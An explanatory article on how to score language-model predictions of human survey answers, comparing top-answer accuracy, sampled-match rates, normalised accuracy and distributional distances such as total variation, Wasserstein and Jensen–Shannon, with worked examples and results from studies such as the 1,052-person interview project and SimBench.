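# Scoring AI predictions of human opinions: accuracy, distributional distances and proper scoring rules

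## What is predicted, and what a score has to do

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on a very large body of human writing to continue a text. Given a survey question and a description of a person, it can produce the kind of answer that person might give. Researchers, pollsters and companies now use this to predict either individual people's answers or the spread of answers in a group. To judge these predictions, they need a score, which is a number that compares a prediction with what real people answered. Several scores are in use, and they can rank the same models differently. Some common ones even favour a simulation whose answers are more predictable than those of the people it simulates.

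Much of the interest in using AI to predict opinions comes from the trouble with ordinary surveys. The Pew Research Center's telephone response rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, according to Berger, Schneier and colleagues. Fewer willing respondents make each poll more expensive, and *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (Alumni Association of the University of Michigan, 2026) presents simulated respondents as a possible way to fill the gap. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that simulations already suit more modest uses in social science, such as pilot studies, in which a researcher tries out a design before paying for human subjects, and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. Some companies use language models to predict which products people will like, according to *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025). *Here Come the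 Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes political campaigns' interest in focus groups of hundreds or thousands of simulated voters.

Governments would like to know what the public values without running a survey for every decision. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* covers an attempt by the Collective Intelligence Project to work out when a model represents a population and when it produces only "a fluent stereotype". Pew Research Center declines to use synthetic surveys for its published findings. In Pew's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who heads its work on survey methods, says the point of a poll is to ask real people, an objection that would remain however accurate the method became. Pew has also run experiments, and Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys did a poor job of estimating the public mood. A score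 is needed to test that claim about accuracy, but not to judge Kennedy's ethical objection.

### Three targets

"Predicting opinion" can mean predicting one person's answer, a group's answer shares (the fraction of its members who choose each option), or a whole population's answer shares.

A model of one particular person is often called a digital twin. Sleegers, in *synthetic respondents*, describes it as a model that uses someone's survey history or demographic attributes to predict their answers to new questions. The amount of information about the person varies widely. One project that Anthis and colleagues review put the transcript of a one- to two-hour interview into the prompt for each of 1,052 people, while *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors (2025)* includes personas that contain only demographics and one that is empty.

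*Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) formally defines what a model of human opinions should predict. Suppose a survey asks a 26-year-old graduate student in a big city what matters most in choosing a job: salary, stability, personal interest or work-life balance. The model should predict the probability that the student would choose each option if asked the same question repeatedly under comparable conditions. Nobody can do that, so a survey normally records a single answer, which the paper treats as one draw from the student's distribution.

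The truth is easier to measure for groups, because a survey collects many answers and shows what share of the group gave each one, subject to sampling error. A group might be Republicans aged 30 to 45, or one much less familiar to pollsters. One dataset in *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares how well models simulate human behaviour, comes from 9,881 online volunteers who answered on a nine-point scale of agreement. The dataset's 22 grouping variables include age, religion and handedness.

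Elections offer an unusually clean test of predictions about a whole population. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with the results of 14 races. The quantity to predict was the margin between the two main parties.

Accuracy on one target does not guarantee accuracy on another. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) uses as a baseline the real survey answers shuffled at random among the respondents. The shuffled answers reproduce the shares of the whole sample exactly but are useless as predictions of individuals. Errors can also cancel between groups. If a model puts support for a policy ten points too high among Democrats and ten points too low among Republicans, and the groups are the same size, the total is still correct. This matters in practice because Smith found synthetic surveys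 especially prone to error for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

A sensible model will miss some individuals however well it understands their group. Ahnert and colleagues list respondents to the 2016 American National Election Study whose votes contradicted everything else recorded about them, including a strong Democrat in California who reported voting for Donald Trump. We can expect a model to assign some probability to such votes, but not to predict this one from the respondent's description.

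### Three ways to get a prediction out of a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. A researcher can ask the model a survey question and read off the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the answer options. For a question about the 2016 vote, Ahnert and colleagues add up the probabilities of "Don", "Tru" and similar openings to get the probability of Donald Trump. This gives a full distribution with very little computation, but it has three problems. The model may begin with "My answer is", in which case the first token doesn't contain the answer. Some providers show only the twenty most probable tokens. The order of the options can also shift the probabilities, which is why Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used another method for their main results in *Emulate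 or Estimate?*.

One can also ask the model to write out a distribution directly, such as the percentage of Protestants who would choose each option. The prompt usually addresses the model as an expert who forecasts other people's answers. Anthis and colleagues expect such prompts to become more common as developers train models more heavily to act as assistants. The request can be for an individual's distribution as well as a group's, and Ahnert and colleagues asked for a separate one for each survey respondent.

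The remaining method is persona prompting, which describes a person or group to the model ("You are a 40-year old Hispanic man") and asks it to answer as them. The researcher repeats the prompt many times, or collects one answer from each of many personas, and counts the answers to get a set of shares. The result of repeating a prompt depends a good deal on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most probable token. At zero it never does, so every repetition gives the same answer and the shares come out at 100 to 0, even if the model's underlying probabilities were close to even. Miller describes a hybrid in which the researcher asks for the answers of 30 people at once.

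These methods can produce quite different predictions from the same model. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models about 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, once for the distribution and once for individual answers in free text, which a second model sorted into the survey's options. For one assistant-style model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the shares calculated from individual answers were more than twice as far from the real shares as those the model stated directly. The gap was much smaller in the version without assistant training. Ahnert and colleagues compared 32 million simulated answers from ten models and found that making the model pick one valid option was reliably better for matching individuals' answers than reading first-token probabilities. For predicting the shares in subgroups, stated distributions did well on three of the four surveys. A score therefore measures a model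 together with the method used to question it, and either may cause a bad result.

Predicted probabilities are also ambiguous. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, that may reflect an estimate that six in ten such people say yes, or only a lack of information about this particular person. Anthis and colleagues warn that token probabilities do not directly represent human diversity. A score can be computed without resolving this ambiguity, because it only compares the predicted distribution with people's answers.

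### What a score is for

Scores are most often used to rank models. A score in arbitrary units is enough for this, as long as the better model comes first.

Ranking models does not show whether even the best one is good enough for a given job. A campaign manager needs a number that has meaning outside the benchmark, and something to compare it with. In Verasight's test, simulated polls missed the margin by 8.3 points and same-day averages of real polls missed it by 6.4 (both are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight). The polling average is the right kind of baseline because a campaign would otherwise use it, though Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in the outcome. Luke Hewitt, a Stanford researcher whom Miller interviewed, adds that the intended use has to be close enough to uses on which someone has already validated the model. In most cases,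 he thinks, we can't yet be confident that it is.

Developers also use scores to train models, so a model can learn any quirks in the chosen score. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five different scores to train models to forecast real-world events. All five scores reward truthful probabilities in theory, but the trained models differed in how they used probabilities and in the kinds of error they made.

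A *scoring rule* takes a predicted distribution and the answer a person gave, and returns a number. Most scoring rules are penalties, as are distances between distributions, so lower is better and zero is the best possible value. For measures that count correct answers, higher is better.

A scoring rule is *proper* if no prediction has a better expected score than the true distribution of answers. If 60% of answers are yes and 40% are no, a proper rule gives the prediction 60/40 an average penalty at least as low as that of any other prediction. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other prediction has a higher average penalty.

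*Calibration* means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the people for whom a calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, about 70 in every 100 answer yes. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because a model can be calibrated without any information about who thinks what if it predicts the population's shares for every respondent. *Overconfidence* means that the predicted distribution is more concentrated than the actual answers. It is easy to overlook because an overconfident model may still be right about which answer is the most popular.

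### Two running examples

Two invented cases make the differences between scores visible. In example A, 60% of a group would answer yes to a question and 40% no, and nothing in the available descriptions separates one camp from the other. The best possible prediction for each member is therefore the same as for the group. Three models make predictions:

| Example A | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| True shares | 60% | 40% |
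| Faithful model | 60% | 40% |
| Overconfident model | 90% | 10% |
| Caricature | 100% | 0% |

All three models predict "yes" as the most common answer. They differ only in the share of people they predict will answer "no", which is zero for the caricature.

Example B uses a five-point scale, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", so that some wrong answers are nearer to the truth than others:

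| Example B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Faithful model | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Caricature | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The caricature again has the correct most popular answer, and even the correct average position, 3, but it leaves out the 60% of people who chose a different answer.

Both caricatures are plausible. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that synthetic respondents tend to portray some answers as nearly universal. Anthis and colleagues cite a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20. People spread their choices widely, with a median of 17, while language models almost always picked 19 or 20. Most readers would want a score to rank the faithful model first in both examples, although someone who only needs to know which side has the majority in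 example A could use any of the three.

There are four main views on how to score such predictions. The simplest is to count correct answers, since a prediction of what someone will answer is either right or wrong. Another view is that a group's opinion is its whole spread of answers, so the score should measure the distance between the predicted distribution and the real one. Supporters of proper scoring rules want to grade each predicted distribution against the answers people actually gave, with a penalty that no model can expect to reduce by misstating the probabilities. Others put little trust in any general score and check whether a decision or study that relies on simulated people comes out as it would have with real ones.

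## The case for counting correct answers

Suppose a political campaign has two leaflets, one about taxes and one about schools, and can afford to send each voter only one. Voters read the leaflet on the issue they care about more and throw the other away. The campaign should send the tax leaflet to every voter who, according to the model, is more likely to care more about taxes, whether the probability is 51% or 99%. The campaign benefits from each voter who receives the right leaflet, and the number who do is the number whose answer the model predicted correctly. Another model with more accurate probabilities but the same top answers would not increase that number.

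The argument depends on all mistakes being equally bad. Suppose the campaign instead phones people to ask for donations, and it gains 1 from calling a supporter but loses 4 from calling an opponent. A call is then worth making only if the chance of support is above 80%, so the campaign needs to know the probability as well as the more likely answer.

A count is also easy to understand ("73% of answers correct") and requires only one predicted option per person, which is what a persona prompt usually returns. Because it checks each prediction against the person it is about, errors can't cancel out across people. Even Ahnert and colleagues' shuffled survey answers score badly. If 60% of people said yes and 40% said no, a shuffled answer matches the real answer of the person it is assigned to only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

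### Predicting 1,052 people from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran probably the best-known test of this kind, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The paper's current version repeats the original simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In summer 2024 the researchers recruited 1,052 US adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant talked with an AI voice interviewer for about two hours about their life story, work, health and politics. They then answered the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

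For each participant, the model received one of five kinds of description and had to choose one option per question. The researchers dropped 27 of the 177 multiple-choice GSS questions because the interview had asked nearly the same thing. The table gives the results on the other 150. The last column gives what the paper calls normalised accuracy, which is accuracy divided by the participants' own two-week consistency.

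| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | |
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.76 |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | |

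Giving the model demographic facts barely improved accuracy over predicting the same answer for everyone, while giving it the interview and survey answers together added more than 12 points. This is good evidence that the model learned something about particular people, though three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

Some correct answers took little predicting because they were already in the interview. The researchers estimate that the answer appears outright in the interview for about one scored question in ten and is at least implied for about four in ten. Most of these answers are facts about the person's life. For questions about political attitudes and votes, the answer appears outright only 2% of the time. The combined simulation got 71% of these political questions right, against 81% for facts and behaviour. A single accuracy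 figure therefore depends a good deal on the mix of questions.

### Near misses and digital twins

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports a much less favorable result. Its 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences. The researchers invited them to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms or willingness to share an article. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and answered the new questions as that person.

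"Accuracy" in this study includes partial credit. It is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. The full twins averaged 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a difference well within chance. An empty persona, with no information about the person, scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629, so most of the full twins' score can be reached without any information about the person.

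The twins look somewhat better when judged by the correlation between their answers and people's, which measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers. The extra information raised this correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. On one outcome, a rating of how much people felt a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

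In the paper's example of how this can happen, two people with similar demographics rate themselves 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which is also one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order. Someone who wants to contact the people most likely to respond would much prefer the full twins' answers, but those answers are no closer to what each person will say.

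Different models and accuracy measures may explain part of why rich information added 12 points in one study and almost nothing in the other. The interviews can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues gained nearly 9 points from survey answers alone. A likelier reason is that their model saw a person's answers to other GSS questions, many on related topics, while the twins had to answer questions on quite new topics.

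### What a count of correct answers rewards

Top-answer accuracy checks whether a person chose the option the model rated most probable. Its expected value is the true probability of that option, so it is highest when the model's top option is truly the most common one. The true distribution always meets this condition, so top-answer accuracy is proper. It is not strictly proper, because any other prediction with the same top option does equally well.

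The sampled-match rate draws one answer from the model and checks whether it equals the person's. The model gives an option with probability *p* and the person gives it with probability *q*, so the two agree on that option with probability *p* × *q*. Adding up over the options gives the expected rate, Σ *pq*. In example A, where 60% of the group would say yes, the faithful model gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the others follow in the same way:

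| Example A | Top-answer accuracy | Sampled-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful model (60/40) | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Overconfident model (90/10) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Caricature (100/0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The caricature scores highest, and the faithful model does no better than the shuffled survey. This holds in general. The sum Σ *pq* is an average of the true probabilities, weighted by the model's, and a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest item. In example A, every percentage point that a model moves from "no" to "yes" raises its expected match rate by 0.2 points, until "yes" reaches 100%. The sampled-match rate is therefore improper, and training a model on it would teach the model to leave out the minority. Averaging the probability that the model gave to each person's actual answer (the *linear score*) has the same problem, because its expected value is the same.

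Partial credit doesn't remove the problem either. On the five-point scale in example B, the faithful model's sampled answers are on average 1.2 steps away from people's answers, so it scores 0.70 on the digital-twin measure. The caricature always answers 3, which is on average 0.8 steps away, so it scores 0.80.

Park and colleagues similarly fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on other participants' choices in economic games, with only demographic facts to describe each person. In each of the five games, the model learned to give every participant the same answer. Its average error was 0.25 of the scale, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for simulations that used only a prompt.

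Their change of model may also have raised accuracy partly by making the guesses steadier, which requires no better knowledge of the person. When they ran the interview simulation twice, the older GPT-4o gave the same answer 79% of the time, about as often as people do, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so 96% of the time. Opus was also 3.5 to 4.5 points more accurate, depending on the description. Yet after a correction for unsteady answers, the two models' correlations with the participants' GSS answers were indistinguishable.

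#### When the model knows only the group

Suppose a model is given only the group a person belongs to. It then has the same information about every member, so the guess most likely to be right for each of them is the group's most common answer.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. In the first, 60 say yes and 40 say no; in the second, 40 say yes and 60 say no. The most accurate prediction is that everyone in the first group says yes and everyone in the second says no. It is right for 120 of the 200 people, and it gets the overall total of 100 yes and 100 no correct. But it increases the difference between the groups from 20 percentage points to 100. This is stereotyping in the sense used here, because group membership predicts the answer far better in the simulation than among real people.

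Such predictions occur in practice. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, Li and Yao (2026) simulated the 2024 presidential vote in nine US states, using 1,000 personas per state, described by little more than age, sex and race. The simulation picked the right winner in eight states. In California, however, 98.2% of the personas voted Democratic and none Republican, while the real shares were 58.7% and 38.5%. Every Black persona voted for Kamala Harris, compared with 83% of actual Black voters. Always predicting Harris is a good strategy for guessing Black voters' individual votes, because it is right for 83% of them, while a model that sampled Harris 83% of the time would be right for at most 72%.

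Top-answer accuracy can also stay the same when a model's predictions improve. Suppose the group in example A consists of two equal halves, one in which 69% say yes and one in which 51% do. If a model starts predicting the correct rate for each half, its predictions become much more informative about who is likely to say no. But "yes" is still the best guess for everybody, so its accuracy stays at 60%.

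### Dividing by people's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so it seems unfair to expect 100% accuracy from a model. Normalised accuracy is meant to allow for this. A value of 1 is usually taken to mean that the model predicts people's answers as well as their own answers from another occasion do, which can make 1 look like the highest achievable score.

The best-known result of the interview project, 85% on the GSS from the original simulations, is a normalised figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns that this is not the share of answers the simulations got right, and *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) was still citing it in November 2026. The raw accuracy of the GPT-4o simulations was 65.6% with the interview and 68.3% with survey answers added. Park and colleagues have since moved the normalised figures to the supplement and put raw accuracy beside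 retest consistency in the main text, which is clearer.

A model's accuracy can exceed a person's retest consistency. Suppose someone would say yes on 80% of occasions and no on 20%, and that two answers given two weeks apart are independent. The person says yes both times with probability 0.64 and no both times with probability 0.04, so the two answers agree 68% of the time. A model that always guesses "yes" is right 80% of the time, and dividing by retest consistency gives it a normalised accuracy of 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18. A model that instead says yes at random 80% of the time would match 68% of the answers and score 1.00, so it ranks lower even though it reproduces the person's behaviour more closely.

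The reason is the same as before. Retest agreement is a sampled-match rate in which the person's retest answer replaces the model's answer. Its expected value is Σ *q*², which can't exceed the largest *q*, the expected accuracy of the best constant guess. The two are equal only if the person always gives the same answer or is equally likely to give each of the answers they would consider.

Retest consistency of 79.5% isn't enough to determine how accurately a perfect predictor could guess the GSS answers. Suppose every question had two options. If all answers were equally likely to change, 79.5% agreement would mean that people give their usual answer 88.4% of the time, and a perfect predictor could expect to score 88.4%. If instead 59% of the answers never changed and the other 41% were coin tosses, agreement would still be 79.5%, but a perfect predictor could expect to score only 79.5%.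 The combined simulation's 72.8% would be 82% of the best possible result in the first case and 92% in the second. Many GSS questions have more than two options, so the real limits are different, but retest consistency alone still doesn't determine them.

Park and colleagues argue that their benchmark is demanding. They compared their participants' consistency over two weeks with published reliability estimates for 131 GSS questions, which come from interviews two years apart. Their participants were more consistent on 108 of the 131, perhaps because some remembered their first answers. The comparison is a fair answer to the worry that the participants were unusually careless, but it doesn't make their consistency an upper limit on a predictor's accuracy. Memory makes people's opinions look steadier than they are, and wavering allows a predictor to be more accurate than people's own earlier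 answers. A ratio of 1 reflects both effects in unknown proportions.

GPT-4o's normalised accuracy was above 1 on several questions. On whether people have a supervisor at work, the simulations were right 83% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.05. On whether a police officer may hit a citizen for using obscene language, they were right 94% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.0, but the correlation with people's answers was −0.01. Nearly everyone had given the same answer, and the simulations could not predict who the exceptions were.

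### Baselines and other replies

Defenders of accuracy can answer many of these objections by always reporting it with a baseline. In Park and colleagues' data, giving everyone the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time. Dividing that by people's own retest consistency of 79.5% gives 0.75, so the demographic simulation's 0.77 is only slightly better. A more informative measure is how far a model gets from this baseline towards people's own consistency. The demographic simulation covers about 5% of that distance and the combined one 67%. Retest consistency is still an imperfect end point, but a score of zero now means that a model does no better than giving everyone the most common answer.

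A baseline can even reverse the apparent order of difficulty. Li and Yao also used GPT-4.1 to predict 100 people's answers to four health questions from a Pew survey, first from general facts about them and then with details of their health habits and beliefs added:

| Question | Share giving the commonest answer | Correct at first | Correct with health details | Final gain over the commonest answer |
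|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the benefits of childhood vaccines outweigh the risks? | 90% | 89% | 94% | 4 points |
| Should schools require vaccination? | 70% | 75% | 81% | 11 points |
| Do the benefits of COVID-19 vaccines outweigh the risks? | 68% | 82% | 88% | 20 points |
| Are medical treatments worth the cost? | 51% | 59% | 75% | 24 points |

The model's accuracy was lowest on the evenly split question, and Li and Yao conclude that it performs worst when opinion is evenly split. But that question is also where the model improved most on guessing the same answer for everyone. On childhood vaccines, its first attempt did no better than such a guess. With only 100 people per question, differences of a few points could be chance.

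A baseline that always predicts the most common answer is easy to beat. A demographic baseline, which uses the past answers of similar people, is often harder to beat. Researchers can also express accuracy as the number of real answers a simulation replaces. Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on some participants' answers to each question and used it to predict the rest. The model needed about 200 people's answers per question to match the interview simulation. In the digital-twin study, a similar model needed only about 75 to match the twins' accuracy. A researcher can compare these numbers directly with the cost of a small survey.

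Defenders of accuracy can also drop the sampled-match rate and use top-answer accuracy, which is at least proper, by asking the model for its single most likely answer or setting the temperature to zero. They can add that a unanimous prediction is a caricature only if someone reads it as a description of the whole group, which the campaign with two leaflets does not do.

Better information also reduces the caricature, because the more a model knows about each person, the more its best guesses differ within a group. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of simulated GSS answers rose from 70% of the human spread with demographic facts to 87% with interviews and surveys. It may not reach 100%, though. If a recorded answer is only one draw from the answers a person might give, as Wang and colleagues assume, even a model that knew everybody perfectly would always guess their usual answers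 and miss the times they depart from them.

All three models in example A are equally accurate, so no baseline can separate them, and always predicting the most common answer does exactly as well. The tie is correct for the leaflet campaign, which would send the same leaflets whichever model it used. But a pollster who needs to know how many people would say no needs a score that distinguishes between the models.

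## The case for comparing whole distributions

If a group's opinion is its whole spread of answers, a score should measure the distance between the shares a model predicts and the shares a survey finds. This breaks the three-way tie in example A. The faithful model has a distance of zero, the overconfident model is 30 points too high on "yes", and the caricature is 40 points too high.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found such a caricature in a real model. They built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from Pew surveys, and used it to compare nine models with the US public and 60 groups within it. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, including approval of Joe Biden. A comparison of only the most common answers would have rated it highly representative of Democrats, even though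 its answers didn't reflect the disagreement among them. The model is long obsolete, but the case for comparing whole distributions still rests on examples like this one.

### Total variation, Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon

The *total variation distance* adds up the absolute differences between two sets of shares, P and Q, and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance is the fraction of people who would have to change their answers to turn one set of shares into the other. In example B, the caricature puts everyone on 3, but 60% of the real group chose another answer, so the distance is 0.60.

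Total variation ignores the order of the options, and Santurkar and colleagues rejected it for that reason. Take a question with four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and suppose everybody answers "a great deal". A model that puts everyone on "a fair amount" and a model that puts everyone on "not at all" are both at distance 1, though one is clearly closer to the truth. The *Wasserstein distance* multiplies each share that has to move by the number of steps it moves, so these two models are at distances 1 and 3. On a scale with N options, it can be calculated from the cumulative shares. If F(j) is the share of people who chose option j or a lower one, then

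W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(j) − F_Q(j)|, summed over j = 1 to N − 1.

In example B, the real cumulative shares are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and the caricature's are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The absolute differences add up to 0.8, so the simulated people would have to move an average of 0.8 steps to match the real distribution.

The two distances can rank models differently. Suppose one model gets example B right except that it moves the 10% who strongly disagree to "strongly agree", while another's only error is to move 15% of the group from 3 to 2. The first model scores better on total variation (0.10 against 0.15), but the second scores better on Wasserstein distance (0.15 against 0.40) because it only confused neighbouring answers.

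The Wasserstein distance, which most readers would prefer here, requires its own assumptions. It treats every step on the scale as equally large. "Refused" has no position on that scale, so Santurkar and colleagues left it out and compared it separately. If the last option was a hedge such as "about the same", they gave it the average position of the others. If the options have no natural order, as in a question about what matters most in choosing a job, the distance would depend on the order in which the survey listed them.

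Information theory offers another family of measures. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose, as both caricatures do. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. In example A it is 0.063 for the overconfident model and 0.164 for the caricature. Some researchers take its square root, which they call the Jensen–Shannon distance. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports that Esin Durmus and colleagues used this distance in their work on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. Elle's paper uses Jensen–Shannon for unordered options and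 Wasserstein for ordered ones, which seems sensible.

### What counts as a good score

Santurkar and colleagues divided the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value, N − 1, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a score from 0 to 1, which they averaged over questions. This scale makes poor predictions look good. In example B, the caricature scores 0.80, and a prediction that uses no information and gives each of the five options 20% scores 0.90. A prediction that everyone strongly disagrees scores 0.50, the lowest score possible in this example.

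This makes some of the OpinionQA results hard to interpret. Across five political groups, from very conservative to very liberal, the early base model ada scored between 0.79 and 0.82, and text-davinci-003 between 0.66 and 0.72. Ada's higher scores may reflect more information about conservatives and liberals, but it would also have scored well if it had merely spread its probability fairly evenly across the answers.

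In the study, each of the 60 groups was more similar to the US public as a whole than any of the models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Santurkar and colleagues warned developers not to treat the score as a target, since a model that perfectly matched a group's opinions would match its prejudices too.

### A benchmark with a baseline built in

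*SimBench* makes the know-nothing prediction part of the score:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(human, model) / TV(human, uniform))

"Uniform" means equal shares for all options. A perfect prediction scores 100, one that does only as well as equal shares scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The benchmark combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. Besides opinion surveys, it includes personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, general-knowledge questions and ratings of jokes. One part has 7,167 questions about whole populations, such as a website's users, and another has 6,343 test cases about groups that share one characteristic, such as an age band or a religion. The researchers tested 45 models. They read first-token probabilities from base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and asked assistant models to state a percentage for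 each option.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed with about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than giving every answer option an equal share. In raw distance, an average of 19 in 100 of Claude's simulated answers would have to change to match the human shares, compared with 35 in 100 for equal shares. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

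Scores also varied widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. Claude scored 67 on the questions from OpinionQA and 44 on those from GlobalOpinionQA, but −38 on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Letting it reason before answering lowered its overall score slightly, to 39.5. The five best models all did worse on questions about a specific group than on the same questions about the general population. Their scores fell by an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are and 1.2 points for men and women. The researchers had picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop on a typical question is probably smaller.

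#### Consensus and division

The benchmark's best-known finding is that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, raises scores on questions where people mostly agree and lowers them where people are divided. The researchers compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and measured division on each question by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all options are equally popular. Where people nearly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as entropy rose (r = −0.94), disappeared at about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. For a yes/no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so example A is well within the range where tuning lowers the score.

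The researchers' explanation is that base models learn to cover everything people write, while assistant training teaches a model to settle on one good answer. They estimate that, on average, more concentrated predictions lowered tuned models' scores by 1.7 points, while other effects of tuning, probably including better understanding of the instructions, raised them by 6.5. A version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained on psychology experiments fits this explanation. It improved on the base model mainly where people were divided, and scored 8.5 overall, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary assistant version.

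Two features of the comparison make the size of the effect uncertain. The researchers read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the tuned models for percentages, and the tuned models did far worse when their answers were also read from token probabilities. Some of the gain on consensus questions may come from asking for percentages. A base model that spread its probability almost evenly over the options would also do well on divided questions even if it had no information about the people involved, so the loss on those questions doesn't necessarily mean that tuning destroyed information about how people disagree.

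#### Nearly even splits

Dividing by the distance to equal shares makes the score very sensitive to error when people are almost evenly split. Suppose 52% of people say yes and 48% no, and a model predicts 60 to 40. The model is 8 points off and equal shares are 2 points off, so the score is 100 × (1 − 0.08/0.02) = −300. If people split 90 to 10 and the model predicts 82 to 18, it is again 8 points off, but equal shares are 40 points off, so the score is 80. In the benchmark's average, one score of −300 cancels out almost four scores of 80. At an exact 50/50 split, the score is undefined because the distance to equal shares is zero.

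The main text of the first version of *SimBench*, from 2025, gives only this question-by-question formula. The final version explains that the reported scores divide by the average distance to equal shares over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.33, an 8-point miss scores 76 on every question, whether people are split 52 to 48 or 90 to 10. This solves the problem within a dataset but not between datasets. The same 8-point miss scores 80 in a dataset where that average is 0.40, and 20 where it is 0.10. A low score can mean that a model predicted badly, or only that the people in that dataset were evenly divided.

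#### Would another distance change the ranking?

The benchmark uses total variation because, according to its appendix, it stays finite when a model gives an answer zero probability, is symmetric and bounded, and is easier to interpret than Jensen–Shannon divergence. The researchers also recalculated the results with Jensen–Shannon, which correlated with total variation at 0.92. A measure of whether the model puts the options in the right order of popularity agreed less closely with total variation (−0.57, where −1 would be perfect agreement). Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on all three measures, but some lower rankings changed slightly. For example, GPT-4.1 was third of the eight models listed by total variation and fifth by Jensen–Shannon.

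This is reasonable evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a quirk of total variation. But total variation and Jensen–Shannon share a fault that can't be detected this way.

### The trouble with small samples

The examples so far measure the distance from a prediction to a group's true shares. In practice the true shares are unknown, and a survey gives only the shares among the k people who answered, which differ from the true ones by chance. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, ask whether a distance still ranks the true distribution as the best prediction when it is measured to a sample like this. They study temperatures, but the mathematics is the same for opinions.

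Imagine drawing k people at random from the group, measuring the distance from a prediction F to the shares in this sample, and averaging over all the samples one might have drawn. A distance *d* is *k-proper* if no prediction has a lower average than the true shares G:

E[d(G, sample of k)] ≤ E[d(F, sample of k)] for every F and every G.

If a distance fails this test, a modeller who knows the truth can expect a better result by reporting something else.

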